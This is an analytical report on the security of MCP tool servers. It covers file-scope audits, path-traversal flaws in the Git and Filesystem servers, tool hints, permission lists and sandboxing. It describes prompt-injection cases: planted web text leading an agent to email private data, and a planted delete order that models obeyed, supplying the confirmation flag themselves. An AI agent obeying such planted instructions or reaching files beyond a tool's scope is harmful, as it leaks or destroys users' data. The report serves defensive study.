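B(t; d) is the set of reads and writes that the tool's name, description and argument list justify in deployment d. The deployment includes the server's version, its launch settings and the folder the user wants it to work in. B also includes the files the program needs in order to run, such as its libraries.

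For server A's `save_note`, B contains writes to the notes folder. If the code checks the title properly, Reach stays inside B. If a title starting with `../` can place a note in the parent folder, Reach includes a write outside B, and one such write is enough for the tool to exceed its scope.

Under this definition, a tool fails only if its limits don't hold, so a tool with no limits passes. Server B, the one with the open shell, passes because its `run_command` tool offers to run anything, which leaves no file outside what its description justifies. Desktop Commander's file tools would also pass when the user leaves the folder list empty.

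B also grows when the user allows more access. Under MCP-FSD's definition, a documented grant of a whole home folder would make B larger, even if the tool needs only one folder inside it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, treats such excess access as a problem in itself.

### How MCP-FSD infers the boundary

A tester can find out what a tool reaches by trying it. Developers rarely write down what it is supposed to reach, so MCP-FSD has to infer B:

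1. It reads the server's launch settings, including the starting folder and any paths in the launch command or environment settings.
2. It picks out the tool's arguments that hold paths.
3. It lists the paths that appear in the code behind the tool.
4. A language model drafts a list of permitted folders from the launch settings, the path arguments and the tool's description.
5. If the code needs paths that the draft omits, such as libraries or system settings, MCP-FSD adds them.
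6. It divides the list into folders that the tool may change and folders that it may only read.

MCP-FSD then checks that an ordinary call still works under these rules and that part of the disk remains off limits, because the test involves hiding a fake credential there.

Inferring the boundaries is the weakest step in the method. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the inferred boundaries are right. A boundary that is too tight makes legitimate access look like a violation, and one that is too loose hides real violations. A successful ordinary call shows only that the boundary isn't too tight for that call.

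The fifth step could also make the boundary too loose. If a developer has hard-coded a path to a folder that the tool should not use, MCP-FSD might accept that path as necessary. Part of the audit's standard would then come from the code being audited.

The evidence for an intended limit varies a lot between tools. A launch setting that names one folder is good evidence, and so is a check that the developer tried to write. A tool's name is poor evidence because it can be ambiguous. The researchers' example is `read_build_log`, which might be meant for a single project's logs or for any log on the machine.

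Asking developers would help check whether inferred access limits are correct. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, generated lists of the permissions that servers need and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. MCP-FSD has no comparable check. The exact folders a tool should use are probably harder to infer than the general kinds of access a server needs.

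### From 21,097 listings to 2,818 flagged servers

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Listings in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Open-source listings | 17,919 |
| Local open-source servers selected to run | 7,222 |
| Servers sorted by function | 4,806 |
| Servers with results from static analysis | 4,292 |
| Servers flagged for a missing or weak path check | 2,818 |

The researchers left out copies of other projects, archived projects, hosted services and servers whose code they couldn't obtain. They then tried to start the remaining 7,222 servers. They succeeded with 86.3% of Python servers and 72.7% of servers for Node, the program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a browser, but only 23.5% of servers written in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust. Python and Node servers therefore make up 97% of the servers that started, and 84% of those that started came from one registry, PulseMCP. The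 results describe public servers that are easy to install, and they may not hold for others.

A language model sorted the 4,806 servers into twelve functional categories and flagged those whose tools appeared to make file-related calls, take paths, read files or write files. It flagged 2,131 servers (44.3%) for at least one of these. That share is within the range of the earlier counts of file functions in source code, 23.9% to 82%.

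Of the servers with a file flag, 787 (16.4% of all sorted servers) didn't have the label "FileSystem". By our arithmetic, that is 37% of all servers with some file power, so someone who avoids only the servers labelled as file tools would still install many that handle files. The mismatch is often legitimate, since a server that gives an agent long-term memory has to save it somewhere. The researchers treat the mismatch as a rough signal for further checks, and they had no independent labels to test it against.

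For the static analysis, a language model identified each tool's path arguments, traced them to file operations and looked for a check along the way. It flagged 2,818 of the 4,292 servers with results (65.7%) and reported 10,304 findings.

The 65.7% is not the share of file servers with bad path checks, because MCP-FSD flagged 2,818 servers for bad checks but gave only 2,131 of the sorted servers a file flag. At least 687 of the 2,818 therefore had no file flag. Some of the path-check findings concern paths inside web addresses and may not involve local files. The sorting may also have missed file use that is visible only in the code, and some findings are presumably false alarms. Caution is also warranted because MCP-FSD rated only 61.8% of the findings as errors, and the rest as warnings or notes.

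### How path checks fail

A sound check first works out where a path leads by resolving any `../` steps and following symbolic links, which are folder entries that point somewhere else. It then tests whether that location is inside the permitted folder. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026), a study of 24 published MCP flaws, adds that the check has to examine the same resolved path that the file operation will use. Otherwise the server may approve one location and open another.

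MCP-FSD looks for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No check | The tool passes the path straight to the file operation |
| Prefix comparison | The code compares text, so permission for `notes` also admits `notes-private` |
| Web address traversal | A path inside a web address can lead outside the intended location |
| Link changed after the check | A link points somewhere safe during the check and elsewhere when the file opens |
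| Block list | The code rejects some known bad patterns and accepts everything else |

Missing checks were the most common single problem, at 36.4% of findings. The four kinds of flawed check together made up 61.6%, so developers had often tried to limit file access.

The official Filesystem Server, whose main protection is its list of permitted folders, had two of these failures. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) reports that the server could open unintended files when a path began with the same text as a permitted folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes how links inside a permitted folder could lead out of it. Both problems could affect even users who had set up the list correctly, until the maintainers fixed them in version 2025.7.1.

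### Three runs for each tool

Static findings can be wrong, so MCP-FSD tests some of them by running the server. It keeps those it can connect to a particular tool that takes a path, might return file contents and runs locally. It places a fake credential outside the inferred boundary and a harmless file inside it. A language model then tries different arguments until the tool returns the credential or the attempts run out. If an attempt works, MCP-FSD carries out three runs:

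| Run | File requested | Sandbox | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake credential outside the boundary | Off | The response contains the credential |
| 2 | Harmless file inside the boundary | On | The tool works normally |
| 3 | Fake credential, with the same request as in run 1 | On | The response doesn't contain the credential |

The 150 confirmed cases passed all three runs. In 136 of them, the exact text of the fake credential appeared in run 1 and was absent from run 3. In the other 14, the researchers relied on different evidence, such as a changed file or a change in the form of the response.

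A plain path was enough in 144 of the 150 confirmed cases, while the other six needed a path embedded in a valid file, such as a Word document or a 3D model. Only 38 of the attacks, about a quarter, defeated an explicit check in the code, so the rest had no such check to defeat. In the static findings, however, flawed checks outnumber missing ones. One possible reason for the difference is that many checks that look flawed in the code are hard to defeat in practice.

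The sandbox was nono, a program that uses macOS's built-in Seatbelt sandbox. It stopped the attack in all 150 cases, but MCP-FSD counted only cases where it did, so this isn't a success rate. A tool that leaked the credential in run 3 would have been excluded from the total. The researchers conclude that sandboxing "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries", but a test with this rule can't show that.

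In 150 cases, the same operating-system limits allowed a normal call and blocked an attack that the server's own code had let through. The evidence is weaker for some cases, because the response in run 3 was only empty or harmless and didn't show what the sandbox had blocked.

### Why 150 is neither a rate nor an upper bound

The paper doesn't report how many tools were tested, so a rate can't be calculated. Each of the 150 cases is a pair of a tool and a boundary, so one server can account for several. Dividing 150 by the 2,818 flagged servers (5.3%) doesn't give the rate either, because it mixes tools with servers and treats every untested server as safe.

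The true number of tools that exceed their scope could be much higher. MCP-FSD didn't test remote servers or those that wouldn't start. It looks mainly for file contents in the response, so it can miss a tool that overwrites a file outside its scope and returns only "done". The researchers separately examined one such case, the server mcp-architect, which builds a storage path from a project name that the caller supplies. A test call wrote a file outside the storage folder, but the sandbox blocked the same call. MCP-FSD also doesn't search for combinations of tools in which one writes a file and another later reads it.

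The true number could also be lower than 150, since a boundary drawn too tightly would cause permitted access to be counted as a confirmed case. The evidence is stronger for the 13 findings that the researchers chose to report to developers. For 11 of them, the code or configuration contained evidence of an intended limit, such as a path check or a fixed storage folder. Only two relied entirely on what the tool's description implied. But the researchers gave priority to findings with a clear limit, so the evidence for the cases they didn't report may well be weaker.

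The test also begins after the agent has decided to make the harmful call. Sun and colleagues found that agents often rewrite suspicious arguments before sending them. In one case study, the agent kept replacing a harmful path with an ordinary project number, so VIPER-MCP needed five rounds of rewording to get a complete attack through. The 150 cases show what the servers would allow, though a careful model might refuse some of the requests.

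### The Git server's staging tool

The official Git server's `git_add` tool can reach much further than its name suggests. It takes the location of a repository (the project's folder) and a list of files to stage, which means selecting them for the next saved version of the project, called a commit. It is meant to stage only files in that repository.

OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026), an advisory in a public database of open-source flaws, explains that versions before 2026.1.14 didn't check whether the listed files were inside the repository. The server passed the list to a function in the git library GitPython, and that function didn't check either. A relative path containing `../` could therefore name a file elsewhere on the disk, such as a private SSH key.

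Staging copied the file's contents into git's own storage. If the agent then called `git_diff_staged`, which shows staged changes, the response contained the file's text. The agent could also copy the file to another machine by committing and pushing it. In MCP-FSD's terms, B covered the repository, while Reach extended to files outside it that the server's account could read.

The fix instead passes the list to git's own command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository. `git_add` otherwise works as before. The limit now depends on git's check and on the server continuing to use it.

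MCP-FSD tested the older version in all three runs. Without a sandbox, a staging call followed by a diff call returned the fake credential. With the sandbox on, the same two calls worked for a file inside the repository, but the attack failed with a permission error.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), the flaw's entry in the official catalogue of software flaws, dates from 25 February 2026 and rates its severity as medium, at 6.4 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw the next day and recorded no known exploitation.

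The maintainers had already fixed two other flaws that allowed access outside the same server's limits. One was in `git_init`, a tool that could create a repository in any folder the server could write to. If that folder held the user's SSH keys, later calls could stage and display the keys without leaving the new repository. Checking only that files were inside the current repository would not have prevented this, because the tool had already broken the limits by creating the repository there. The maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25. OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025) rates the flaw as moderate, whereas He and colleagues list it as critical, so severity labels are a poor guide to how much a tool could access.

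The other route involved a launch option that restricts the server to one repository. The server didn't check the repository paths in later calls against this restriction. According to GitLab, version 2025.12.18 resolves both the permitted path and the requested one, including any links, before comparing them. That version still had the `git_add` flaw, so a user who had restricted the server to one repository could have lost a file from outside it.

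### How accurate the classifiers were

The researchers compared two of MCP-FSD's classifiers with hand-assigned labels. One flags tools whose file access goes beyond what their name and description imply, and the other flags path checks that an attacker could bypass. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the classifier flags.

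| Classifier | Items labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool exceeds its description | 300 | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Path check can be bypassed | 297 | 95.3% | 99.3% |

These scores are excellent, but they measure agreement with people who examined the same static evidence, not whether an attack works. They also depend on the share of items that were real problems. In the sample for path checks, 142 of the 297 items were real problems, and the classifier wrongly flagged 7 of the other 155. If only one item in ten were a real problem, we calculate that the same error rates would give a precision of about 71%.

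### Differences between Python and Node servers

Node files account for 54.3% of the static findings and Python files for 42.6%. These shares depend partly on how many servers of each kind MCP-FSD analysed and how large those servers were, so Node servers aren't necessarily worse.

Python developers seem to leave the check out more often, while Node developers seem more often to write one that doesn't work. Python accounted for 53.8% of the missing checks, and Node for between 57% and 63% of each kind of flawed check. We calculate that missing checks make up about 46% of all Python findings but at most 31% of Node findings.

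The researchers attribute the Node pattern to MCP's official TypeScript kit, which has no built-in function for keeping a path inside a folder, so developers write their own. This is plausible, but they don't test it by comparing servers that use a ready-made check with servers that don't. A few projects also strongly influence these shares, since a quarter of the flagged repositories produced 52.5% of the findings.

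### Commands, network and databases

We found no similar audit of commands, network access or databases that sets a boundary for each tool and tests whether the tool stays inside it. Existing audits of these powers measure other things.

*Exposed by Design* tested 414 remote servers and found signs of command injection in 38 (9.2%). It also found signs of request forgery, in which a caller makes the server contact an address it shouldn't, in 29 (7.0%). One document-processing server had a tool that would fetch any web address. When the tester gave it the internal address where Amazon's cloud service supplies credentials, the response took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, which suggested that the server could reach that address. The developer fixed this by limiting the tool to a list of approved sites.

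That test used the same forbidden addresses for every server, so it would not detect a tool that was meant to contact one company's service but could contact any public site. The same audit counted 687 tools that offered a shell without requiring a login, and many of them would pass an MCP-FSD-style boundary test, as server B would.

VIPER-MCP also looks for flaws, and it found one in the computer-control agent bytebot. Bytebot's tool for writing files inserted the file path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted path could run other commands. Testing each power separately can miss this kind of flaw, since a test that recorded only which files the tool could reach would have understated the problem.

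*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula much like MCP-FSD's but covers every kind of effect. A tool fails the test if it has effects its description doesn't mention, or if it doesn't do what the description promises. The study found an inconsistency in 9.93% of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. Most were mismatches in what the tool does, particularly descriptions that promise too much, which has little to do with excess power. The test compares the code only with the description, so an unrestricted shell passes if it is accurately described.

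*SkillScope* (2026) comes closer to testing a boundary because it compares each action with what the user's task requires. It covers running commands and sending data out, as well as reading sensitive files. But it examines agent skills rather than tool servers, and its boundary changes with each request, so an action that is acceptable for one task can be excessive for another.

A version of the three runs seems feasible for network and database tools. A tester could set up a web address outside the permitted ones, or put a marked record in a table that the tool isn't supposed to read, and see whether the tool reaches it. *MCP-SandboxScan* records network activity only as signs of intent or blocked attempts, so it doesn't test this.

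Commands would be harder to test than file access. A list of permitted programs is a much weaker limit than a list of permitted folders, because permitting a single program such as Python can give an agent almost as much power as a shell.

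## Can servers declare their powers, and do the declarations hold?

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server declare very little about its powers. Each tool can carry four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour, but no hint can name a power, such as running commands, or a limit, such as access to only one folder. Between a sixth and two thirds of tools carry hints, depending on the sample, and most hosts ignore the hint that marks a tool as destructive. Researchers have designed much more informative permission lists, but a list restrains a server only if something outside the server enforces it.

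### The four hints

Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the hints, which the specification calls tool annotations, in a March post on the project's blog. If a developer leaves out a hint, the host should assume the cautious default. The last two columns give our answers for example servers A, which saves notes, and B, which gives the agent an open shell.

| Hint | Question | Default | Server A | Server B |
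|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something, not just add to it? | Yes | No, if it never overwrites a note | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | No, since it would post another notice | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with things outside a closed environment? | Yes | Yes, because of the notice | Yes |

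The correct hint values for B are the defaults, so a shell tool with no hints is labelled accurately. But a weather lookup with no hints gets the same label.

Even honest hints can give the wrong impression. A developer can truthfully mark a tool read-only even if it can read any file on the disk, including the user's SSH keys. Each hint also covers every use of a tool, so a database tool that can both count and delete orders has to be marked destructive even when the agent is only counting.

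MCP's designers argued about whether annotations were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a host could use an annotation it couldn't trust. The designers compromised on a rule that hosts must distrust annotations from untrusted servers. In practice, according to the blog post, most hosts treat any installed server as trusted, even one written by a stranger.

The July revision of the specification didn't change the hints, judging by the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March, including ones about secrets and unsafe output. None is on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, which includes others from as late as October.

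### The end of folder roots

The revision deprecated roots, a feature that lets the host tell a server which folders are relevant. The server sends a `roots/list` request, and the host replies with addresses such as `file:///home/user/projects/myproject`. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) page, servers should respect the boundaries of these folders, but the protocol doesn't enforce this.

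Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that few hosts or servers used roots and that roots were less useful because they were only advisory. Removing them also stops servers from learning about the layout of the user's disk. Roots will remain in the specification for at least twelve months after the July release.

The Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots* page states that nothing replaces the request, and it advises developers to pass paths through tool arguments, resource addresses or the host's configuration. A path passed as a tool argument doesn't limit the agent, because the model fills in the arguments. A folder that the user sets in the configuration can limit the agent if the server's code properly checks paths against it.

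### How many tools carry hints

Estimates of how many tools carry hints vary widely. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from the official registry, with 2,766 tools, and found at least one hint on 41.2% of the tools. Of the servers, 72 had hints on every tool, 122 had hints on none, and one had no tools. Because developers annotated all of their tools or none, a few large servers can change the percentage considerably.

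*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, a Tongji University study of 100 popular GitHub projects, found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%).

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) report the highest figure in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They collected 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry and found that developers had set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of them. But the hint has no meaning on a read-only tool, and it was meaningful on only 12.9% of the tools. Developers marked 3.1% of the tools as destructive.

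### How often the hints are right

We found no study that checks the accuracy of hints across all kinds of tools. The closest is *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which covers destructive tools in 1,000 repositories from the official registry. The paper counts a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models labelled a sample of 366 tools, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 269 of the tools as destructive.

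From this sample and a separate check for tools their search had missed, they estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88%. Another 20% have the hint but no confirmation step. A tool without the hint counts as destructive by default, so leaving it out is not a false declaration.

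Declaring a destructive tool safe is worse. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive. Destructive tools would still run without approval in 5.4% of tool-host combinations. Every host would follow the same rule, so about 5.4% of the destructive tools their search flagged must be marked this way and have no confirmation step. Including tools the search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

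Developers may have set some of these hints in good faith. MCP distinguishes destructive changes from ones that only add something, so a developer could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive even though Yao and colleagues would count it as destructive.

### What hosts do with the hints

Hints matter only if hosts act on them. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and development kits and found that 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, while 7 generally asked before every call. Of the remaining two, Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, used the hints to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code let a language model decide. On the other 39, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to approval.

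VS Code, a popular code editor, normally asks the user to confirm a tool call but skips this step if the tool is marked read-only. A false claim of safety can therefore have more effect than an honest warning, because a developer can use a hint to remove a confirmation in VS Code but not to add one.

To check their reading of the code, Yao and colleagues built a small server with a `delete_note` tool marked as destructive and asked agents to delete a particular note. The coding agent opencode and four development kits did so without asking the user.

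Some developers add a confirmation argument instead, so the tool won't run unless the call includes something like `confirm=true`. But the model fills in that argument too. When Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete a second note, models that tried to follow it supplied the confirmation in 127 of 169 attempts, even though the planted text hadn't mentioned confirmation.

### Comparing descriptions with code

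A tool's description can convey much more than four hints, if it is accurate. Shi and colleagues, whose definition of a mismatch appears in the previous section, tested this with a program called DCIChecker:

1. It finds each tool in a server's Python code and extracts the tool's name, arguments and description.
2. It collects the function behind the tool, helper functions up to three calls away, and sensitive operations such as web requests.
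3. It asks a language model whether the description and code are consistent. In a separate prompt, it asks whether they are inconsistent.
4. If the two answers differ, a third prompt weighs the reasons for each and decides.

It matters to ask the model about both consistency and inconsistency because the wording of the question influences its answer. On 400 hand-checked tools, asking only about consistency found 47.2% of the real mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the reported mismatches were false alarms.

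The 9.93% mismatch rate given earlier is a share of all the tools, including 2,170 that DCIChecker could not check because they had no description. Of the 17,030 it could check, 1,907 (11.2%) had descriptions that didn't match their code. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of these mismatches. By our arithmetic, that is about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those checked.

One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as only saving generated code but also changed the file's permissions. The 2.8% leaves out some hidden powers because Shi and colleagues count undeclared functions separately. For example, they would put a local file search that also searched cloud storage in that separate group.

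The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the tool did. This can be dangerous if the missing part is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool for a financial exchange would ask for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order immediately.

The true mismatch rate is probably somewhat higher than 11.2%. Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker found 97.5% of the mismatches in the hand-checked sample, but half the tools in that sample were ones it had already flagged. People found mismatches in 5 of the 200 tools it had passed. If the same error rates held for all 17,030 tools, about 13% would have mismatches, and DCIChecker would have found about 83% of them. These estimates are rough because they depend on those five cases.

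DCIChecker also did better than its rivals on the sample. It found 192 of the 197 real mismatches, while a reconstruction of MCPDiff, an earlier method, found 90. Other researchers had used MCPDiff on 10,240 servers.

### Whether descriptions state limits

Even an accurate description can leave out a tool's limits. The Tongji researchers sorted the descriptions of their 1,856 tools by how much guidance they contained. Only 7.0% included a security restriction, a warning against misuse or a limit on access. Another 27.8% included practical constraints, such as the input a tool needs. The descriptions of the tools' arguments included practical constraints for 77.2% of tools, but security limits for only 1.8%.

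The researchers then tried adding such guidance. Their program, SpellSmith, rewrites descriptions to warn the model about dangerous uses and has the model review its planned call. In tests with 792 malicious prompts designed to exploit flaws in servers, attacks succeeded 0.13% of the time. This suggests that better descriptions can help a great deal, but the protection depends entirely on the model, because the server would still carry out a harmful call if it received one.

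### A permission list modelled on Android

Bühler and colleagues propose that each server come with a list of the permissions it needs, much as an Android app does. Their system, AgentBound, has 18 permissions, including reading files, writing files, running commands and making outgoing connections. They chose these by collecting 16 uses of AI agents from the literature, matching each to Android permissions, and comparing the result with macOS permissions. They dropped those that make sense only on a phone and added a few that desktop programs need.

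AgentBound has no specific permission for databases. It treats a database as a network connection or a file, so its permissions don't distinguish reading one record from deleting them all.

Bühler and colleagues created permission lists for 296 of the 300 most-starred servers on PulseMCP. For each server, a language model read the code and documentation five times and drafted a list each time, with a reason for every permission. A stronger model then combined the drafts into a final list.

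| Permission | Share of the 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Make outgoing connections | 83.1% |
| Read environment settings | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |

Only a small minority of servers needed to run commands or manage other processes. This supports the earlier suspicion that many of the "system functions" Li and colleagues found in popular servers only read environment settings.

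### How accurate the lists are

The 80.9% accuracy figure given earlier is based on few replies, because the developers of 71 of the 96 servers didn't respond. We calculate that 17 accepted the list, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it, so the percentage is 17 out of 21. One developer objected that the server didn't need to read local files because it only contacted online services.

A more informative check compared the generated lists with lists that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries (96.5%). High agreement is easy to reach here, because almost no server needs a camera or Bluetooth. We estimate that giving every server only the three most common permissions would already get about nine entries in ten right.

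Twenty-eight of the 48 lists passed the stricter test of having no errors. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing permissions. If a sandbox enforced those lists, some servers would fail at legitimate tasks until someone added the missing permissions. An unnecessary permission is harder to notice because the server keeps working.

### Informing the user and enforcing the list

A list of a server's powers is useful even if it only informs the user. Someone who sees that a weather server's list includes writing files can decline to install it, and an auditor can compare the list with the code. But a dishonest developer can still write a server that uses powers missing from its list.

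Android avoids this weakness because the operating system enforces an app's permissions. AgentBound similarly enforces permissions on MCP servers by running each one in a container. The user turns each general permission into a specific one, such as one folder or one web address, and the container blocks everything else. MCP-FSD proposes a narrower version, with a separate file scope for each tool.

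Bühler and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a server they wrote to steal an SSH key:

| How the server ran | Could it read the key? | Could it send the key out? |
|---|---|---|
| Without a sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| With the network blocked | Yes | No |
| With files and the network restricted | No | No |

They also tested a malicious copy of a Google Maps server. Its code disguised a second web address as a series of numbers and assembled the address while running. A user reading a list of the server's permissions would have seen only a request for network access, which is normal for a map server. The container allowed connections to Google's address and blocked connections to the disguised one.

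Enforcement slowed the servers only slightly. On a Mac, starting a server typically took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer, and each operation took 0.6 milliseconds longer on average.

AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that targeted the computer's resources and exceeded the permitted limits. The researchers had excluded attacks that stayed within those limits, so this result mainly shows that the sandbox works as designed. AgentBound did not stop a database attack on a server that needed its database, or a tool description containing instructions to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server.

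Another weakness is that the container downloads and installs the server before it restricts the network, so malicious code that runs during installation could contact any address. Installing the server before giving the container any of the user's files or keys would reduce the risk.

### Tools that need broad permissions

The main objection to permission lists is that the most powerful tools legitimately need broad permissions. Server B can't do its job without permission to run commands, and a reader can learn little from that one entry about what the server will do. Counting entries wouldn't help, since server A would again need more than B.

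Enforcement largely answers this objection for the user's own machine. In a container, B's shell could use only the folders and addresses the user had allowed, whatever command the agent chose. It could still delete everything in a permitted project folder, but it couldn't open SSH keys stored elsewhere. The restriction would make some servers less useful, because a server meant to manage the whole computer can't do so from inside one folder.

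A sandbox helps much less with online services. Permission to contact GitHub's address covers both reading a bug report and deleting a repository, if the user's access token allows both. This is a serious limitation because most of the privileged calls that Zhang and colleagues counted went to the internet or to remote services. Narrower access tokens and read-only database accounts protect these services better.

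### Users who approve everything

Users may also approve whatever a server requests. AgentBound's tests can't show how often users would do this, because a single tester gave consent every time.

Results from Yao and colleagues show that if hosts asked for approval unless a tool was marked safe, the share of destructive combinations that run without approval in ordinary applications would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that their search flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share that prompt a request for approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People asked to approve so many harmless calls may well stop reading the requests.

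Permission lists should need fewer approvals, because the user approves a folder or an address rather than every call. With AgentBound, the user still has to approve again when the folder changes between runs. But a careless approval does less damage, because AgentBound stops any server that requests a kind of permission missing from the server's list. A dishonest developer can get around this by requesting every permission at the start.

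Narrow defaults would protect users who don't read the questions they're asked. GitHub's server has an optional read-only mode, and the MCP blog reports that about 17% of the server's users have turned it on. Some of the others must need to make changes, but many have probably kept the default.

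## How often can one server, or a few together, read private data and send it out?

A single public server can rarely take in a stranger's text, read private data and send it elsewhere, but several servers together can do all three. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Server* (also known as *Parasites in the Toolchain*), confirmed all three powers on only 2 of 1,360 servers. From their counts, we calculate that ten servers picked at random would together cover all three about 21% of the time.

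Both figures are probably too low for real users, because the test runs couldn't use many tools that need an account and people don't pick servers at random.

### Why the combination matters

Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) why these powers are worse together than apart.

If an agent can only read web pages, an instruction planted in a page can at most make it give the user a bad answer. An agent that can only read the user's files sees no text from strangers that could mislead it, and it has no way to send out what it reads. But if an agent can do both and also send email, someone who has never touched the user's computer could plant an instruction on a web page that gets the agent to find private data and email it to them.

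The tools can come from different servers. The host puts every server's results into one conversation, so the model can copy text from one server's result into the arguments of another server's tool. Zhao and colleagues blame MCP for not separating outside text from the decision to call a tool, and for not limiting a tool to the access that the current task requires.

One set-up they tested, which they describe as typical for office work, combines the official Fetch server, the official Filesystem Server and a Gmail server. Each has an obvious use, and a user could reasonably install all three in one afternoon.

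A single server can also have all three powers. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which could read bug reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could carry private data out. Server B, with its open shell, also has all three, and server A has none.

The MCP project cites Willison's argument in its blog post on tool hints. It warns that reviewing proposed hints one at a time makes it easy to miss how they interact, and that a tool's risk in a given session depends on those interactions.

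In trials by Zhao and colleagues, combinations of tools from popular servers leaked private data, though the results varied widely between models. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models with several servers at once. Data crossed a boundary in violation of the test's policy in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases, depending on the model. Extra instructions in the prompt cut the rate to as little as 0.3%, but they worked much better for some models than others.

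### How Zhao and colleagues sorted the tools

Zhao and colleagues published the first version of their census in September 2025 and have revised it since. They began with 12,700 servers from PulseMCP, MCP Market and a GitHub list called Awesome MCP Servers. They kept the 2,191 that a user can download and start with one standard command, and connected to 1,360 of these, which offered 12,230 tools.

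The sample is therefore about a tenth of the servers collected. It leaves out those that need compiling or special preparation, so it covers the ones that are easiest to install.

They looked for three powers, one for each step of a theft:

| Power | What the tool can do | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Take in outside text | Fetch text that a stranger may have written | Web search, social media posts |
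| Read private data | Read local files or the user's own records | Opening a file, listing contacts |
| Send data out | Send or publish any text to an outside address | Sending an email, posting to a website |

The sorting had four steps:

1. A small client connected to each server and saved the name, description and arguments of every tool.
2. Three language models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4) read each server's full tool list. A tool received a label only if all three models agreed.
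3. Three people reviewed the labelling, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.72).
4. The researchers ran tools to confirm that they really had the powers in their descriptions.

An early version of the paper gives a full set of server counts based only on the descriptions. The revised version gives the counts after the test runs. We calculated most of the percentages below ourselves.

| | From descriptions | Confirmed by test runs |
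|---|---|---|
| Tools with at least one of the powers | 5,666 (46.3%) | 1,062 (8.7%) |
| Servers with at least one | 1,067 (78.5%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| Servers that take in outside text | 602 (44.3%) | 128 (9.4%) |
| Servers that read private data | 521 (38.3%) | 155 (11.4%) |
| Servers that send data out | 363 (26.7%) | 96 (7.1%) |
| Servers with all three | 93 (6.8%) | 2 (0.1%) |

### Why the test runs confirmed so few tools

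The test runs confirmed fewer than one in five of the tools that the models had marked as having the power. Some of the others don't have it, but many couldn't be tested.

According to Zhao and colleagues, about 30% of the servers needed an access token from an outside service that was hard to join, for instance because it required a credit card or a company account. Others depended on Kubernetes, a MySQL database or a desktop application, which would have taken a lot of resources to set up for so many servers. Some servers didn't run reliably even when set up correctly.

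A server can often start and list its tools without an account, then fail when the agent calls a tool. This would explain why the researchers could connect to all 1,360 servers but could not test many of their tools.

The lists of servers with the most risky tools support this explanation. When tools were marked from their descriptions, a server for Canvas, a teaching platform, had the most, with 52. Servers for Azure DevOps and Freshdesk had 45 each, and one for Mailchimp had 38. A tester would normally need an account to use these services. None of the four servers is in the top ten after the test runs. The tenth server on that list had eight confirmed tools, so at most eight of Canvas's 52 can have been confirmed.

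The models seem to have applied other labels too freely. They marked 32 tools on a Spotify server as taking in outside text. A stranger can write the title of a public playlist, but that gives much less opportunity for an attack than a web page or an email. Some labels of this kind would rightly fail in test runs.

We would treat 8.7% as a minimum for the share of tools with at least one of the powers. The 46.3% is a rough upper estimate that could still miss some tools, because one dissenting model was enough to remove a label.

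### How many servers have all three powers

The fall from 93 servers to 2 is even steeper than the fall in tools, but a steep fall is expected because a server needs three separate confirmations to stay in this group. The test runs confirmed 21% of the servers marked for outside text, 30% of those marked for private data and 26% of those marked for sending. If these results were independent, only one or two of the 93 would pass all three. The other 91 servers may still have the combination.

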